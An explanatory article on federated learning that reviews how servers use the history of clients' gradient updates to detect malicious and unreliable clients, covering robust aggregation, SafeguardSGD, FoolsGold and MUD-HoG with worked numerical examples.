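# Detecting malicious and unreliable clients in federated learning from the history of their gradients

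## What does the server see, and which clients must it tell apart?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server holds the model. Many clients, such as phones, cameras or hospitals, each train a copy on their own data and send the server only the resulting change to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the photos and typed messages on people's phones, which would make good training data for image classifiers and keyboard suggestions but are private and large in quantity.

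The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't check their work directly. An attacker who controls some of the clients can send updates that damage the model, but an honest client with a bad camera can also send updates that look suspicious. A single update is often too noisy to tell the two apart. However, the server receives updates from the same clients repeatedly, so it can use their history to look for attackers while keeping honest clients whose data are poor or just unusual.

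### What happens in one round

Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server sends the current model, a vector of parameters $w_\tau$, to all the clients or to a random selection of them. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes and arrives at slightly different parameters, $w'_{\tau,i}$. What it sends back is its update. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, define the update of client $i$ in round $\tau$ as the old parameters minus the new ones:

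$$\nabla_{\tau,i} = w_\tau - w'_{\tau,i}$$

The server then averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples $|D_i|$ out of the total $|D|$, and moves the model by that average times a step size $\eta$:

$$\nabla_\tau = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,\nabla_{\tau,i}, \qquad w_{\tau+1} = w_\tau - \eta\,\nabla_\tau$$

For example, three clients might train a model whose single parameter is now 0.50. Client A has 600 images and trains the parameter down to 0.40, so its update is 0.10. Client B has 300 images, ends at 0.44 and sends 0.06. Client C has 100 images, ends at 0.70 and sends −0.20. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.058, and with $\eta = 1$ the new parameter is 0.442. Averaging the three trained models with the same weights also gives 0.442, which is why papers treat sending updates and sending models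 as interchangeable.

A real update is much longer. One small network that McMahan and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 parameters, so each client sends that many numbers per round. In a very simple text model, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal which words the user typed, but a deep network's update is much harder to interpret.

Many papers call the update "the gradient". This is exact, up to a scale factor, when the client takes a single step of gradient descent, as *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) assumes for simplicity. After several steps, the update is an accumulation of gradients.

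Nothing limits how far one client can pull the plain average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker who knows the other updates can set any weighted average to any value. In the example above, suppose client C, which holds a tenth of the data, wants an average of −1. A and B contribute 0.078 between them, so C sends −10.78, which contributes −1.078 after weighting.

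### Three kinds of client and four attacks

Gupta and colleagues sort clients into normal, unreliable and malicious. A normal client follows the protocol and has good data. An unreliable client also follows the protocol, but part of its data is of low quality. Their example is a cheap device with a poor camera and a weak processor. They simulate the camera by blurring half of the client's images, and the processor by letting the client train on only a random 30% of its data. Some other papers instead call a client unreliable when its contributions have not raised the model's accuracy for several rounds. A client with a blurry camera may still have kinds of image that few other clients have, so the model can lose useful information if the server drops that client.

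A malicious client sends updates intended to damage or steer the shared model. It may be a genuine device under an attacker's control or a fake one added by the attacker. The literature often calls such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing that covers any arbitrary behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and biased samples among the causes of Byzantine failure, so in their usage a client could be Byzantine without anyone intending harm. So broad a term is a problem if the server is going to expel clients, though not if it only aims to limit damage.

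Attacks divide by their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on everything, while a targeted attack causes chosen errors and leaves other predictions intact. Gupta and colleagues test two of each:

- In sign-flipping (untargeted), the client reverses the sign of every number in its update, which pushes the model away from what the client's data would teach it.
- In additive noise (untargeted), the client adds random numbers to its update, which in their tests come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.01.
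- In label-flipping (targeted), the client relabels all its examples of one class as another before training, for instance every "1" as a "7".
- In multi-label-flipping (targeted), the client relabels several classes as the same wrong one, for instance "1", "2" and "3" all as "7".

Sign-flippers and noise-adders tamper with the update, while label-flippers tamper with the data and then train as normal, so their update is calculated correctly from false labels. Unreliable clients are easiest to confuse with noise-adders, because both tend to differ from normal clients in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues also test backdoor attacks, which are targeted attacks that cause the model to make mistakes only on inputs containing a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

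### Limiting the damage or naming the sender

One response to bad updates is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the plain average with a rule whose result a minority of clients cannot move very far. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median, which takes, for each parameter, the median of the values the clients sent. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers the server is set up to tolerate. In the three-client example, the median of 0.10, 0.06 and −10.78 is 0.06, so client C's enormous update has very little effect.

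Neither rule identifies the attacker, and the same client can try again in the next round. With detection, the server flags particular clients as malicious and can then exclude them, so it must know which client sent each update. The two approaches can be combined. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the server removes the clients it has flagged, restarts training with the rest, and can use a robust rule to withstand the few attackers it missed.

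Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks, because they discard honest information. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, trained a neural network on MNIST with no attacker and measured an error rate of 4% with the plain average, 6% with the median and 11% with Krum. The theory behind these rules also relies on an assumption that is usually false in federated learning. The proof for Krum assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and Yin and colleagues assume the same of the clients' data.

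### How researchers make clients' data differ

Clients' data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client holds, in effect, a random sample of the whole pool. Otherwise they are non-IID. McMahan and colleagues treat non-IID data as a defining feature of federated learning, because the data on a phone reflect its user's habits. To reproduce this in an experiment, researchers usually take a public dataset, often one with ten classes of images, and divide it so that clients hold different mixes of classes. Two scales for the amount of skew are common, and a higher value means more skew on one but less on the other.

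The first uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the shares tend to be, with lower values making them more skewed. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* that all clients get the same mix as $\alpha$ grows towards infinity, and each client gets a single class as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. Gupta and colleagues use 0.9. The method is still in regular use, and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses 0.5.

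The other scale is the "degree of non-IID" of Fang and colleagues, where higher means more skewed. They split the clients evenly into as many groups as there are classes and assign each training example of class $l$ to group $l$ with probability $p$, and otherwise to one of the other groups. With ten classes, $p = 0.1$ makes each example equally likely to go to any group, so the data are IID, while $p = 1$ gives each client examples of only one class. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5 by default.

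The Dirichlet rows in the table are made-up but plausible draws for one client, with the full $\alpha$ applied to each of the ten classes. The other rows follow from the definition if the classes are the same size and the remaining examples are spread evenly over the other groups.

| Setting | One client's class shares in %, largest first |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 0.9 | 30, 20, 15, 11, 8, 6, 5, 3, 1, 1 |
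| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 66, 22, 8, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Degree of non-IID 0.1 | 10 for every class |
| Degree of non-IID 0.5 | 50, then about 5.6 for each of the other nine |

"Dirichlet 0.9" does not mean the same thing in every paper, so values of $\alpha$ can only be safely compared between papers that share a convention. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten classes their 0.9 gives each class a parameter of only 0.09, and the resulting client looks like the 0.1 row of the table. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) and *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) instead split each class across the clients, which also leaves clients with different amounts of data. In the 2024 paper, clients have data from only two or three classes at $\alpha = 0.05$ and a fairly balanced mix at $\alpha = 5$.

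The two scales also differ in how closely honest clients resemble one another, and converting the numbers would not remove that difference. With 100 clients and ten classes, the degree-of-non-IID method produces ten groups of ten clients with the same expected mix of classes, so an honest client usually has several others like it. A Dirichlet draw gives each client its own mix, so an honest client may resemble no other, which is probably harder for a detector that looks for outliers.

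Skew in the clients' data also lowers accuracy without any attacker, so falling accuracy is weak evidence of an attack. Hsu and colleagues report 86.0% accuracy for centralised training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With plain federated averaging and 5 of 100 clients taking part in each round, accuracy fell to around 35% as the clients' data became more skewed.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

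Zhang and colleagues score detectors with three numbers. Detection accuracy is the share of all clients that the detector classes correctly as honest or malicious. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags as malicious, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious clients that it misses. In their standard set-up for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 28 of 100 clients are malicious, which ties the three together:

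$$\text{detection accuracy} = 1 - 0.72 \times \text{FPR} - 0.28 \times \text{FNR}$$

In a CIFAR-10 test with plain averaging and an untargeted attack, a simple detector that looked only at the size of each client's updates flagged nobody. It still had an accuracy of 0.72, with an FPR of 0.00 and an FNR of 1.00. Another detector in the same test used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal updates, and flagged clients whose updates it reproduced badly. It flagged everybody, which caught all 28 attackers but gave an accuracy of 0.28.

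Fairly high accuracy can hide the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested the autoencoder detector against A Little is Enough, a backdoor attack that keeps its updates within a range that robust rules tend to accept. With plain averaging, detection accuracy was 0.80 on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the detector caught every attacker but wrongly flagged about 20 of the 72 honest clients. On CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged about 9 honest clients and missed 10 of the 28 attackers. Which result is better depends on what the server does next. If it then applies a robust rule, that rule can cope with a few missed attackers, but it can't recover what the model would have learned from the honest clients the server has expelled.

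Gupta and colleagues report a different measure, the detection ratio. It is the share of a given type of client, such as label-flippers, that the detector identifies in each round, averaged over all rounds of training. Unlike the other three measures, it falls when detection is late, which is useful. But it doesn't count honest clients flagged by mistake, so a detector with a high detection ratio can have any false positive rate.

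## Why look at many rounds instead of one?

A single update is noisy because the client trains on random batches of its data. Even the same client starting twice from the same model would send two different updates. It helps to write the update of client $i$ in round $\tau$ as a sum of four parts:

$$\nabla_{\tau,i} = g_\tau + b_i + a_{\tau,i} + \varepsilon_{\tau,i}$$

- $g_\tau$ is the common gradient, the direction in which everyone's data taken together would move the model. It changes from round to round but is the same for every client.
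- $b_i$ is a lasting offset that comes from the client's own data. A client with mostly images of the digit 7 pushes the model towards recognising 7s in every round.
- $a_{\tau,i}$ is whatever an attacker adds. It is zero for honest clients.
- $\varepsilon_{\tau,i}$ is sampling noise, which is zero on average and independent from one round to the next.

Treating the offset as constant is a simplification, because the gradient from a client's data depends on the model's current parameters. But it is enough to show what can and can't be inferred from a client's history.

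### What averaging removes

Suppose the server averages each client's updates over $l$ rounds and then compares the averages. The common gradient drops out of the comparison because every client has it. If the noise in one round has standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum of $l$ independent noise terms has variance $l\sigma^2$ and therefore standard deviation $\sqrt{l}\,\sigma$. Dividing by $l$ gives $\sigma/\sqrt{l}$ for the average. A shift $s$ that the client repeats every round is still $s$ after averaging, so its size relative to the noise is

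$$\frac{s}{\sigma/\sqrt{l}} = \frac{s\sqrt{l}}{\sigma}$$

An attacker might shift one parameter by half a standard deviation in every round. The server can't detect this from a single round, because honest clients often stray further by chance. Averaged over 16 rounds, the shift is 2 standard deviations of the remaining noise, and over 36 rounds it is 3. The table shows what happens if the noise is Gaussian and the server flags any client whose average is more than 2 standard deviations too high. An honest client without an offset has a 2.3% chance of exceeding that limit, however many rounds the server uses.

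| Rounds averaged | Noise left, in σ | Attacker's shift, in standard deviations of that noise | Chance of flagging an attacker with shift 0.5σ | Chance of flagging an honest client with offset 0.2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 16% | 5% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 36 | 0.17 | 3 | 84% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5 | 99.9% | 50% |

The last column shows a drawback of using many rounds. An honest client's unusual data also produce a lasting offset, which averaging doesn't remove. As the server observes more rounds, smaller honest differences become statistically significant. If the honest offset were 0.5σ, as large as the attacker's shift, the two clients would be equally likely to exceed the limit in every row. A long history can therefore show that a client is consistently different, but the server needs other information to decide whether the reason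 is malice.

Averaging also doesn't help detect an attacker who adds fresh random noise in every round. It shrinks that noise along with the sampling noise, so the server has to check how much the client's updates vary.

Adding up a client's updates works as well as averaging them. In the sum, an attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, observed both rates in a test where the attackers behaved honestly for half a pass through the data and then began to attack. An honest client's distance from the median client grew at roughly the square-root rate. An attacker's distance grew at the same rate until the attack began, and linearly after that.

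### Why rules without memory fail

A Little is Enough exploits the fact that these rules judge each round separately. The malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, and all send the mean shifted by some multiple of the standard deviation. How far they can shift it without being detected depends on how many attackers there are. Allen-Zhu and colleagues put the limit at 0.3 standard deviations for 4 attackers among 10 clients, and at about 1.5 for 24 among 50. With a shift of 0.3, a malicious value is usually closer to the mean than an honest one, so a rule that looks for outliers misses it.

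The damage adds up because the shift is in the same direction every round. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients, 4 of them attackers, and got about 21% accuracy with either the coordinate-wise median or Krum. Training on only the six honest clients gave 91.7%.

This might only mean that nobody has yet found a good enough rule for a single round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no such rule exists. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the names on the updates, with a new shuffle in each round. Any rule without memory has this property, because a name only carries information if the server can connect it to earlier rounds. For any such algorithm there is a training problem, with a single minimum, on which the expected error after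 $t$ rounds is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^\star) \;\geq\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $x^\star$ the best possible parameters, $\delta$ the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $\mu$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". More rounds of training don't reduce this error. The theorem requires enough clients that $\delta n \geq 4(1+\log t)$.

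The proof constructs two situations that look identical to a server without memory. In both, there are 600 clients, of whom up to 60 may be malicious. In the first situation, everyone is honest and draws from the same data, which contain a rare kind of example. Each client has a 1 in 60 chance per round of drawing it and sending an unusually large update, so the server receives about ten such updates per round. The server should use these updates, because the best model has to account for the rare examples. In the second situation, the rare examples don't exist, and a few of the 60 malicious clients fake the large updates each round. With probability at least one half, the attackers can match the honest pattern in every round of training. The best model differs between the two situations, so any model the server produces is wrong for at least one of them.

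The problem is easy if the server records which client sent each update. After 60 rounds, it has received about 600 large updates. If everyone is honest, each of the 600 clients has sent about one. If the large updates are fake and the attackers take turns sending them, 60 clients have sent about ten each and the other 540 have sent none. This only works if the same clients stay malicious. If the attackers can be different clients in each round, the theorem extends to algorithms with memory.

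The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule without memory can still do well against a particular attack. The theorem also shows only that memory is necessary, not how to use it.

### Worker momentum with centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy has the clients do the remembering. Each honest client keeps a running average of its gradients, called worker momentum, and sends this in place of the latest gradient:

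$$m_{\tau,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_i(w_\tau) + \beta\, m_{\tau-1,i}$$

Here $g_i(w_\tau)$ is the gradient that client $i$ computes for the current model, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights of old gradients shrink. With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, then 0.081 and so on. If the noise is independent between rounds, its standard deviation eventually falls to $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)} \approx 0.23$ of the original, the same as for a plain average over 19 rounds. The weighted average lags somewhat because its older gradients were computed on older versions of the model.

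An attacker does not have to compute its momentum correctly. But with momentum, the honest clients' messages lie much closer together, so the attacker must make its shift much smaller to hide among them.

The server combines the messages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result $v$, measures how far each message is from $v$, shortens any difference longer than a radius $r$ to exactly $r$, and moves $v$ by the average difference:

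$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

The earlier three-client example had updates of 0.10, 0.06 and −10.78. Suppose the previous result was 0.058 and the radius is 0.1. The honest clients' updates differ from the previous result by 0.042 and 0.002, which are within the radius, so the server leaves them unchanged. It clips the attacker's difference from −10.838 to −0.1. The average of the three differences is then −0.019, so the new result is 0.039. With three clients and this radius, no client can contribute more than 0.033 to the change in the result, however large its update.

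With a suitable step size and amount of momentum, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over $T$ rounds, falls roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

This goes to zero as training continues, which avoids the permanent error of rules without memory. Attackers still slow training down, and adding clients doesn't reduce the part of the delay that depends on $\delta$.

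The proof assumes that the same clients are malicious in every round and make up at most 10% of the total. It also assumes that each honest client's gradient is, on average, the gradient of the same overall loss, so $b_i = 0$ for every honest client in the notation above. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover non-IID data, and Karimireddy and colleagues themselves warn that methods built on this assumption may fail in federated learning.

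Their main experiment trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five clients were malicious in most of the tests, and 11 were in a test of inner-product manipulation, an attack that pushes the combined update against the true gradient. Both shares are well above the 10% in the proof. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping was the best rule in almost all cases. Against A Little is Enough and inner-product manipulation, momentum with centred clipping performed almost as well as training without attackers.

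Another of their experiments had no attackers and is more relevant to honest clients with unusual data. They sampled MNIST so that each class had half as many examples as the one before, then shuffled the data and divided them equally among 16 clients. Each client computed its gradient from one image at a time. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) reached at most 75% accuracy, which is the share of the data in the two most common classes. These methods treated gradients from the other eight classes as outliers. Centred clipping didn't have this problem, because it shortens an unusual update without discarding it.

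Like the median and Krum, centred clipping with momentum tolerates attackers without identifying them. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanently removing suspected clients a high-risk decision.

### SafeguardSGD: evicting clients whose sums drift away

Allen-Zhu and colleagues do remove clients. Their method, SafeguardSGD, keeps two running sums of updates per client, one over a short window and one over a long window. When a window ends, its sum starts again from zero. In each round the server does the following:

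1. It adds each remaining client's update, divided by the number of remaining clients, to both of that client's sums.
2. For each window, it picks a "median" client, meaning any client whose sum lies within a threshold distance of the sums of more than half of all clients.
3. It evicts every client whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the median client's sum, in either window.
4. It averages the updates of the clients that are left and moves the model.

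If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the sums over the long and short windows, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ the thresholds, client $i$ stays only while

$$\lVert A_i - A_{\text{med}}\rVert \leq 2\theta_A \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert B_i - B_{\text{med}}\rVert \leq 2\theta_B$$

Each threshold grows with the square root of its window's length, apart from logarithmic factors, because noise in honest clients' gradients accumulates at that rate. An attacker that shifts its gradients by a constant amount drifts linearly, so it eventually crosses the threshold. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that a shift small enough to stay within the threshold has only a small effect on training.

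The windows fix a weakness in an earlier method by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, which added up updates over the whole of training. Even honest clients can drift far by chance over that long, so the threshold has to be high. An attacker can behave well for most of training and then use up all the deviation the threshold allows in a short time. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had 4 of 10 clients send their gradients multiplied by −5. The attack could continue for five passes through the data without detection, and when it began midway through training, accuracy fell to 10% (random guessing) within one pass.

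SafeguardSGD is guaranteed, with high probability, never to evict an honest client. This assumes that all honest clients' updates equal the same gradient on average and differ from it only by bounded noise. It also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that they keep their identities. The first assumption again sets $b_i$ to zero. With non-IID data, an honest client's sum also drifts linearly, and the eviction rule cannot distinguish it from an attacker's.

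Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients, 4 of them malicious. The two windows lasted 500 and 3,000 rounds, or one and six passes through the data. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent; training on honest clients alone reaches 91.7. The best rival in most rows is Zeno, a rule that scores each update by how much it reduces the loss on a small batch of examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the scaled-reversal attacks against their own method. In these attacks, malicious clients reverse their gradients and shrink them to 0.6 or 0.7 of their original length.

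| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Best rule without memory | Attackers caught, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little is Enough | 91.8 | 33.4 | 4 |
| Sign-flipping | 92.1 | 59.7 | 4 |
| Label-flipping | 92.4 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 77.3 | 0 |
| Reversed, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Reversed, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1 | 33.4 | 1, 2 and 4 in three runs |

The first row fits the averaging calculation well. After 100 rounds of A Little is Enough with a shift of 0.3σ, noise should put the sums of two honest clients about √200 ≈ 14σ apart per parameter. The sums of an honest and a malicious client should be about √(30² + 10²) ≈ 32σ apart, where the 30 comes from the accumulated shift and the 10 from the honest client's noise. The second distance is about 2.2 times the first. In the experiment, honest clients were between 5.3 and 6.3 units apart after 100 rounds, while an honest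 and a malicious client were at least 12.5 apart. SafeguardSGD caught all four attackers within 150 rounds.

In the sign-flipping row, the plain average reached 81.4%, which is better than any of the robust rules without memory but well below SafeguardSGD.

The label-flipping row matters most for a server that wants to find attackers. SafeguardSGD caught none of the label-flippers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues don't see this as a problem because accuracy rose slightly, and they compare the wrong labels to label smoothing, a technique for improving accuracy. However, the attackers in their experiment changed every label $\ell$ to $9-\ell$, which spreads the errors over all ten classes. A targeted attacker who relabels only the 1s as 7s wants one particular error, and overall accuracy is a poor way to notice it. The experiment gives little reason to expect SafeguardSGD to catch such a client.

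Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tried readmitting every evicted client at the end of each long window. This lets clients with a temporary fault rejoin, and accuracy stayed high even under the A Little is Enough attack. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the reset makes the method sensitive to the choice of window, and that the method assumes strictly bounded noise, which rules out even Gaussian noise.

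### FoolsGold: distrusting clients that are too similar

SafeguardSGD looks for clients that differ from the rest, whereas Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, look for clients that are too similar to each other. Their concern was sybils, fake clients that a single attacker creates to gain influence. They showed the danger on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit. One sybil with 1s labelled as 7s made the model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two sybils raised this to 96.2%. An attacker who can create clients freely can outnumber the honest ones, so a rule that relies on an honest majority offers no protection.

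Their method, FoolsGold, adds up all of each client's updates into a vector $H_i$ and compares every pair of clients by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, which an attacker can easily change, whereas changing the direction weakens the attack. The server then gives each client a weight $\alpha_i$ in four steps:

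1. It finds $v_i$, the highest similarity between client $i$ and any other client.
2. It "pardons" clients that resemble a more suspicious one. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies the similarity between $i$ and $j$ by $v_i/v_j$ when calculating client $i$'s weight.
3. It sets $\alpha_i$ to 1 minus the highest remaining similarity, and rescales all the weights so that the largest is 1.
4. It replaces $\alpha_i$ by $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The constant $\kappa$ is normally 1.

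The last step pushes the weights towards the extremes. With $\kappa = 1$, and ignoring the rescaling, a client keeps its full weight if its highest similarity after pardoning is below about 0.38, and loses all its weight if that similarity is above about 0.62.

For example, suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, and an honest client who has the real 1s has a similarity of 0.60 with one of them. Another honest client resembles nobody, so the rescaling changes nothing. Both sybils get a weight of 0. Without pardoning, the client with the real 1s would get a weight of 0.09, and the model would lose most of what it could learn from the only client that labels them correctly. Pardoning lowers that client's similarity to 0.60 × 0.60/0.95 = 0.38 and raises its weight to 0.99.

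FoolsGold assumes that honest clients' data differ enough for their summed updates to point in different directions, so in principle it is weakest when honest clients are alike. In the notation above, SafeguardSGD needs honest clients' offsets to be near zero, while FoolsGold needs them to be large and different from one another. SafeguardSGD might evict a hospital with very unusual patients, but FoolsGold would keep it at full weight. FoolsGold also requires at least one honest client with data for each class, but sets no limit on the number of attackers.

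Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold stopped a label-flipping attack by 990 sybils against 10 honest clients on MNIST while keeping accuracy high. They also tried every pair of true and false digits with five sybils, and the attack never succeeded on more than 2% of the images. In their comparison, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that removes the most distant updates and averages the rest, failed once more than a third of the clients were sybils.

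These results are weaker evidence for using history than they look, because Fung and colleagues turned history off in their main experiments and compared only the current round's updates. They tested history separately, with five sybils whose data were 80% poisoned and who trained on one example at a time, which makes each update very noisy. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold used only the current round and failed when it used the sums. This matches the averaging calculation, which predicts that history helps most when single updates are noisy.

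FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, who has no other attacker to resemble. In a test on network-intrusion records with one attacker, it penalised an honest client that appeared to be colluding with the attacker. With one backdoor attacker on MNIST, the attack failed but accuracy dropped below 80%, mainly because the model became much worse at recognising 7s. Fung and colleagues suggest running Multi-Krum alongside FoolsGold to catch single attackers, and in their test the combination stopped a lone attacker and five sybils at the same time.

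Sybils can also disguise their similarity. One can add a random vector to its update while another subtracts the same vector, so that it cancels in the sum but makes the two updates look different. FoolsGold counters this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output, which worked on MNIST when the comparison used fewer than 10% of them. An attacker can also calculate how similar its sybils' accumulated updates have become and send poisoned updates only when the similarity is low. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that this works with enough sybils. They estimate that an attacker using a very cautious similarity limit of 0.01 needs at least ten sybils for each honest client who holds data from the targeted class.

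*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) confirmed on CIFAR-10 that FoolsGold resists sybils much better than plain averaging. It also notes that the server must store a vector for every client and compare every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons per round for 1,000 clients. Its own method, SybilWall, adapts FoolsGold's approach to networks that have no central server. MUD-HoG, by Gupta and colleagues, instead keeps a short and a long history of each client and uses them to detect different kinds of attack.

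## How do short and long histories sort clients into four groups?

Gupta and colleagues designed MUD-HoG (Malicious and Unreliable Client Detection using History of Gradients) to sort clients into untargeted attackers, targeted attackers, unreliable clients and normal clients. The server looks for one kind of client at a time, and each step checks only the clients that remain after the earlier steps.

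Gupta and colleagues argue that no single similarity measure can separate all the groups, because targeted attackers resemble each other while clients that add noise don't resemble any others. The steps therefore use different histories and distance measures.

### The two histories

In round $\tau$, the short history of client $i$ is the average of its last $l$ updates, and the long history is the sum of all its updates so far:

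$$\nabla_i^{\text{short}} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=\tau-l}^{\tau-1}\nabla_{t,i}, \qquad \nabla_i^{\text{long}} = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\nabla_{t,i}$$

Gupta and colleagues use $l = 3$. The server needs to store only the last $l$ updates and one running sum for each client.

The short history is used to detect clients whose updates are wrong as a whole, which shows up within a few rounds. Averaging over three rounds also reduces false alarms. The long history is used to detect clients that push the model slightly in the same wrong direction every round. Fung and colleagues had already summed updates for this purpose in FoolsGold.

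### Nine example clients

Suppose the model has only two parameters and nine clients have trained it for ten rounds. The server doesn't have access to the first column of the table.

| Client | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Normal A | (1.0, 0.0) | (10, 0) |
| Normal B | (1.0, 0.2) | (10, 2) |
| Normal C | (0.9, 0.1) | (9, 1) |
| Normal D | (1.1, 0.1) | (11, 1) |
| Sign-flipper | (−1.0, −0.1) | not needed |
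| Noise attacker | (1.0, 3.0) | not needed |
| Two label-flippers | (0.95, −0.4) each | (9.5, −4) each |
| Unreliable client | (0.6, 0.6) | (8, 3) |

For the normal clients and the label-flippers, the long history is exactly ten times the short one. This isn't true for the unreliable client, whose average over all ten rounds is (0.8, 0.3). That average is much closer to the normal clients than its short history is, because part of its recent deviation was noise.

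Several steps compare clients with a median. Gupta and colleagues don't specify which kind of median they mean. The example uses the coordinate-wise median.

### Step 1: sign-flippers

A sign-flipper reverses its update without changing its length, so the server has to look at the direction. It computes the median of all the short histories and flags client $i$ as a sign-flipper if

$$d_{\cos}\left(\nabla_{\text{med}}^{\text{short}}, \nabla_i^{\text{short}}\right) < 0$$

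Gupta and colleagues call $d_{\cos}$ the "cosine distance", but it behaves as cosine similarity. They note that it gets smaller as the angle grows, which is true of the similarity and not of the distance. Cosine distance normally means 1 minus the similarity. That distance is never negative, so the test would never flag anyone if it used it. With cosine similarity, the test flags clients whose short history is more than 90° from the median.

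In the example, the median of the nine short histories is (0.95, 0.1). The sign-flipper's cosine with this median is −1.00, so the server flags that client. The noise attacker has a cosine of 0.41, the unreliable client 0.78, the label-flippers 0.88 and the normal clients at least 0.99, so they all pass.

Averaging makes an honest client less likely to fail this test by chance. The sign of the cosine depends only on the component of the update along the median's direction. Suppose this component averages 1 for an honest client, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.8. A single update would then fail the test 11% of the time, but an average over three rounds would fail only 1.5% of the time.

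The test probably gets less reliable late in training. As the model approaches its best parameters, the common gradient shrinks towards zero, but the sampling noise doesn't. If the common gradient fell from 1 to 0.2 and the noise stayed the same, even the three-round average would fail about a third of the time.

Comparing every client with one median takes one comparison per client. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with CONTRA, an earlier defence that compares every pair of clients. The reduction may not extend to the whole algorithm, because the clustering in the next step generally also compares pairs.

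### Step 2: noise attackers

A noise attacker usually passes the first test, because random noise is as likely to point with the median as against it. The noise is also tiny in any single parameter. But it affects every parameter, and the small deviations add up to a long vector. Noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ parameters has an expected squared length of $ds^2$, so its length is about $s\sqrt{d}$. Gupta and colleagues use $s = 0.01$. In a network with 40,000 parameters, the noise has length

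$$0.01 \times \sqrt{40{,}000} = 2$$

If the attacker draws fresh noise each round, averaging over three rounds divides this by $\sqrt{3}$, leaving about 1.15. The attacker is therefore still far from the other clients unless their own updates vary by a similar amount.

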